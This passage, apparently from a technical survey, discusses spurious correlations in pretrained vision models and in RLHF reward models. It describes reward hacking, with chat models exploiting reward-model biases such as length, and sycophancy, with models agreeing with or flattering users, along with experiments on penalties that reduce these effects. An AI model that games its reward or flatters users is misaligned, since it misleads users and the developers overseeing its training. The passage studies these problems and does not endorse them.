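Many developers now start from models trained on billions of web images, which makes results on held-out environments harder to interpret. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that such training sets cover so many styles that they may already contain the test environment. For example, the held-out sketches in PACS are not an unknown environment for a model trained on millions of sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises a similar concern about the pretrained networks that DomainBed uses.

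A larger training set does not by itself remove spurious features. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Olawale Salaudeen criticises the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Pretraining can still help a great deal, as the frozen features did on the tumour images from unseen hospitals.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested whether models that process both images and text can learn to resist spurious correlations in general. The researchers fine-tuned two such models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on examples with increasingly many kinds of spurious correlation, then tested them on kinds absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the new kinds rose with the variety of the training data, but accuracy on ordinary images fell. The researchers suspect this is because the models normally use shortcuts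 to do well on ordinary images.

### Reward models

Language models bring the problem into their own training. Developers often train a chat model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and a *reward model* learns to score the preferred answer higher. If the two scores are r₁ and r₂, the reward model estimates the chance that people prefer the first answer as

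exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The chat model then learns to write answers that get high scores. If people tended to prefer longer answers in the comparisons, the reward model may overrate length, and the chat model will produce ever longer answers. This training therefore moves the reward model's inputs away from the data it was trained on and toward answers it overrates.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the approach of Veitch and colleagues. They group answers by a recorded nuisance variable, such as length, and penalise the kernel distance between the groups' score distributions. The marginal version compares all answers across groups, while the class-conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones. They derive only the marginal version from their causal graph, but test both on an 8-billion-parameter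 Llama 3 model.

In the experiment on *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, the researchers put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and of the rejected answer in the other 20%. After training, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and counted the prompts where all 50 contained the phrase. This was true of 92.7% of prompts with no penalty, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the class-conditional penalty.

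This ranking contradicts their causal graph but fits how they built the data. They added the phrase based on which answer was preferred, so the label causes the nuisance, and class-conditional invariance is the right kind. Preferred answers make up 80% of the answers with the phrase and 20% of those without it, so a marginal penalty penalizes the reward model for scoring preferred answers higher.

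In every prompt, however, the user suggests the *correct* answer and asks for confirmation, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment therefore measures how well training removes a stock phrase. It gives little evidence about sycophancy in the usual sense because it doesn't test whether a model will contradict a user who is wrong.

In another experiment, the researchers linked every positive review to a particular concept, such as food, and then had the model classify reviews as positive or negative. The bias score is zero if mentioning the concept does not affect the answer. The table averages over three concepts for each source of reviews and gives accuracy on the reviews that mention the concept.

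| Reviews | Bias: no penalty | Bias: marginal | Bias: class-conditional | Accuracy: no penalty | Accuracy: marginal | Accuracy: class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB (films) | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 74% | 88% | 58% |
| Amazon (shoes) | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 67% | 65% | 82% |

The class-conditional penalty gave the lower bias for eight of the nine concepts, because the marginal penalty can miss shortcuts that the class-conditional one penalises. Suppose the reward model gives a high score to "positive" if the review mentions food and to "negative" if it doesn't. Each review appears with both answers, so exactly half of the answers get a high score whether or not the review mentions food, and the shortcut satisfies marginal invariance. It violates class-conditional invariance because, among *preferred* answers, it always scores the right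 answer highly when the review doesn't mention food but gets negative reviews of food wrong. However, the class-conditional penalty also reduced accuracy on film reviews to well below that of the model with no penalty, and Wang and colleagues leave that trade-off to future work.

The marginal penalty did better on real human judgements. The researchers filtered a public set of conversations down to 35,567 comparisons that mention a demographic group, then measured how much age, race and gender affected the trained model's decisions. The average effect was 0.121 with no penalty, 0.084 with the class-conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. People read the answers before choosing between them, so the text causes the label. Under Veitch and colleagues' theory, the marginal penalty is the right one in this case if a confounder links the group to the preference. The paper gives no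 error bars, so the ranking of the two penalties is uncertain.

Other researchers avoid choosing a penalty by changing the training pairs. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use another language model to list what makes an answer good, then have answers rewritten based on that list. Some new pairs differ in one real quality, such as factual accuracy, so that the reward model learns to notice it. Others differ mainly in superficial features and are labeled "tie", so that it learns to ignore them. This is data augmentation, which does not depend on the direction of causation, and it does not require a list of spurious features. However, the list of real qualities must be correct, because the reward model may learn to ignore any that are missing.
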